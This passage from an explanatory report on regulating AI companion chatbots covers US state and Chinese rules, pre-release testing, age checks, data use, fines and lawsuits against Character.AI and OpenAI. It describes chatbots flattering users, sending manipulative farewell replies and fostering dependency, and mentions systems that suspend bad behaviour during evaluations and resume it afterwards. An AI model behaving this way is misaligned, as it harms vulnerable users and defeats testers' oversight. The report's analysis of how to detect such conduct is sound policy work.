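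California, New York and Connecticut also require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators in California must report how many referrals they made each year, but these counts will not show whether anyone got help. In the experiment with first-semester students, texting a fellow student helped more than talking to a bot, which suggests that people with ordinary loneliness should be referred to each other. The experiment did not test a chatbot that encouraged students to make contact.

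Restrictions on what a chatbot may say can be challenged on free-expression grounds. American courts generally accept duties to state plain facts more readily than bans on content, so notices are legally safer than Connecticut's list. In China's measures, the article that forbids inducing dependence also forbids "historical nihilism" and content that violates socialist core values. This creates a more serious danger, because a provider that must screen intimate conversations for attempts to induce dependence can also screen them for political content.

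### Tests for manipulation before release

OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy. China now requires a safety assessment before a companion service launches, and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service and how the provider handles emergencies, but the requirements listed by the law firm Latham & Watkins don't include an experiment on whether the chatbot makes people dependent.

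Regulators could use the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues as a basic test of any public app, without the company's help. One of the six apps it covered scored zero, so companies can evidently pass.

A chatbot can pass every trial in a test and still sometimes fail in use. If it passes all of 1,200 independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 / 1,200, or one in 400. At that rate, an app whose users say goodbye a million times a day would send 2,500 manipulative replies daily.

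Harm is harder to detect when it affects few users. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave bad advice only to the susceptible 2% of its simulated users. If testers choose 100 users at random from such a population, the chance that none is vulnerable is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. Even if the sample includes two vulnerable users, their results may be lost in the average. Testers should therefore deliberately simulate gullible, grieving and dependent users and report their results separately.

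The test conversations also need to be long. In the farewell audit, the user left after only four exchanges, so a companion that pleads only with people who have used it for a year would pass. Some systems may also detect that they are being tested. The European Commission gives the example of a system that suspends its bad behaviour during an evaluation and resumes it afterwards. Repeating the tests on real conversations after release would help with both problems, but would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

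### Who may use it

California's strictest duties apply if the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages may owe them to very few users. Connecticut's also apply if the operator has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor. But operators there have a defence if they had reason to believe that the user was an adult, and they may try to rely on a false birthdate. China requires providers to identify minors. It bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors, and requires a guardian's consent before children under 14 can use other companions.

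Companies have also added protections for minors. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for users it knew to be minors. It is unknown whether those teenagers then spent more time with friends or moved to another app.

Better age checks require more personal data, and an app that holds people's sexual confessions is a bad place to keep copies of their passports. In an invented example, an app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Software that guesses age from users' messages catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults, who would have to show proof of age or lose their companion.

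Parental controls involve a similar trade-off. China's rules let parents see summaries of a child's chatbot use, which could alert them to a crisis or reveal what a teenager has confided about them. Connecticut's ban on encouraging secrecy makes sense as protection against a grooming chatbot, but a child abused by a parent may be safer keeping secrets from that parent.

Age is also a crude measure of vulnerability. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize China's rules for relying on it and propose taking users' mental state into account. The rules would then cover a suicidal 40-year-old, but companies would also have to infer the mental health of everyone who writes to their chatbots.

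The objection that regulation limits adults' freedom is strongest here. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft rules with the laws of New York and California. She finds that the American approach lets adults decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China's treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their human relationships. A widower who enjoys his companion chatbot and still sees his friends has good reason to prefer the American approach. But rules that require the operator to let him log off and delete his chats restrict the operator and still leave him free to choose his company.

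### What companies may do with the conversations

Italy has gone furthest in applying data protection law to a companion app. In April 2025 its data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million. The authority found that Luka lacked a legal basis for processing users' data, gave them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no age checks when the investigation began, although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found faults in the age checks Luka added later. The authority did not rule on whether Replika had exploited anyone's attachment.

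Latham & Watkins report that China's measures require providers to get a user's explicit consent before sharing chats with third parties, unless the law provides otherwise. Providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive information in those chats. Users must also be able to copy and delete their chat history, which should make it easier to switch to another company's companion chatbot.

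The companion chatbot provisions in New York, California and Connecticut contain no comparable limits on using or selling chats. General privacy laws cover some of these uses and sales, but in the Character.AI bankruptcy, state officials still had to ask the court to set conditions on the sale of users' data.

### Who pays for harm

Penalties vary widely. China's highest fine is about $30,000, which is what Character.AI spent on roughly three hours of computing in 2026, so the power to suspend a service matters far more than the fine. New York's penalty of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, slightly more than Character.AI earned in its best month.

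California relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. If a chatbot failed to give 10,000 users ten reminders each, and each missed reminder counted as a violation, the users could together claim $100 million, or $1,000 per violation. But they would first have to show that the violations injured them, which is difficult to do when the violation is a missing reminder.

Federal action in the United States has been slower. The Federal Trade Commission does not have to bring a case over the advocacy groups' complaint about Replika. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them.

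The most important court ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense bond with a Character.AI character, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, partly because users have a right to receive them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the output was speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including some that treated the app as a defective product. She did not find that the app had caused the death, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a case.

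No jury considered that question. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others brought by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The terms are confidential. Settlements compensate families sooner and spare them a trial, but they leave other companies without a ruling to follow.

States then began to sue chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, in the first state suit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The suit alleges that the company preyed on children and led them to harm themselves. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging among other things that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State-Led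 Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main allegation is deception. The states claim that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

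Attachment serves mainly as evidence in these suits. The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. Even if the states win, a court might rule only that OpenAI misled the public about safety. That could leave another company free to build the same dependency as long as it made no false claims about safety.

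Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public reply that its protections for young people lead the industry and that "no system can be perfect". The company points to parental controls and break reminders, and says that rules should apply to every AI company. In an earlier suit, OpenAI denied causing the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

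As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot company liable at trial for harm arising from a user's attachment. The suits against OpenAI are pending, and many of the private suits are part of one coordinated proceeding in California.

Causation will be a central problem in such lawsuits. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 25% of people with a warm chatbot came to want it more while liking it less, and warmth accounted for about 4.3 of those 25 percentage points. On those figures alone, the chance that warmth was responsible in any one case is about 17% (4.3 / 25). Adding emotional conversation raises it to about a third. Plaintiffs will therefore need evidence about the individual, which is often available because chat logs record what the companion said and when.

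A plaintiff who wins a suit against Character.AI may still go unpaid. The company's bankruptcy pauses most private suits against it, and people with valid claims will generally have to share whatever assets are left with its other creditors.
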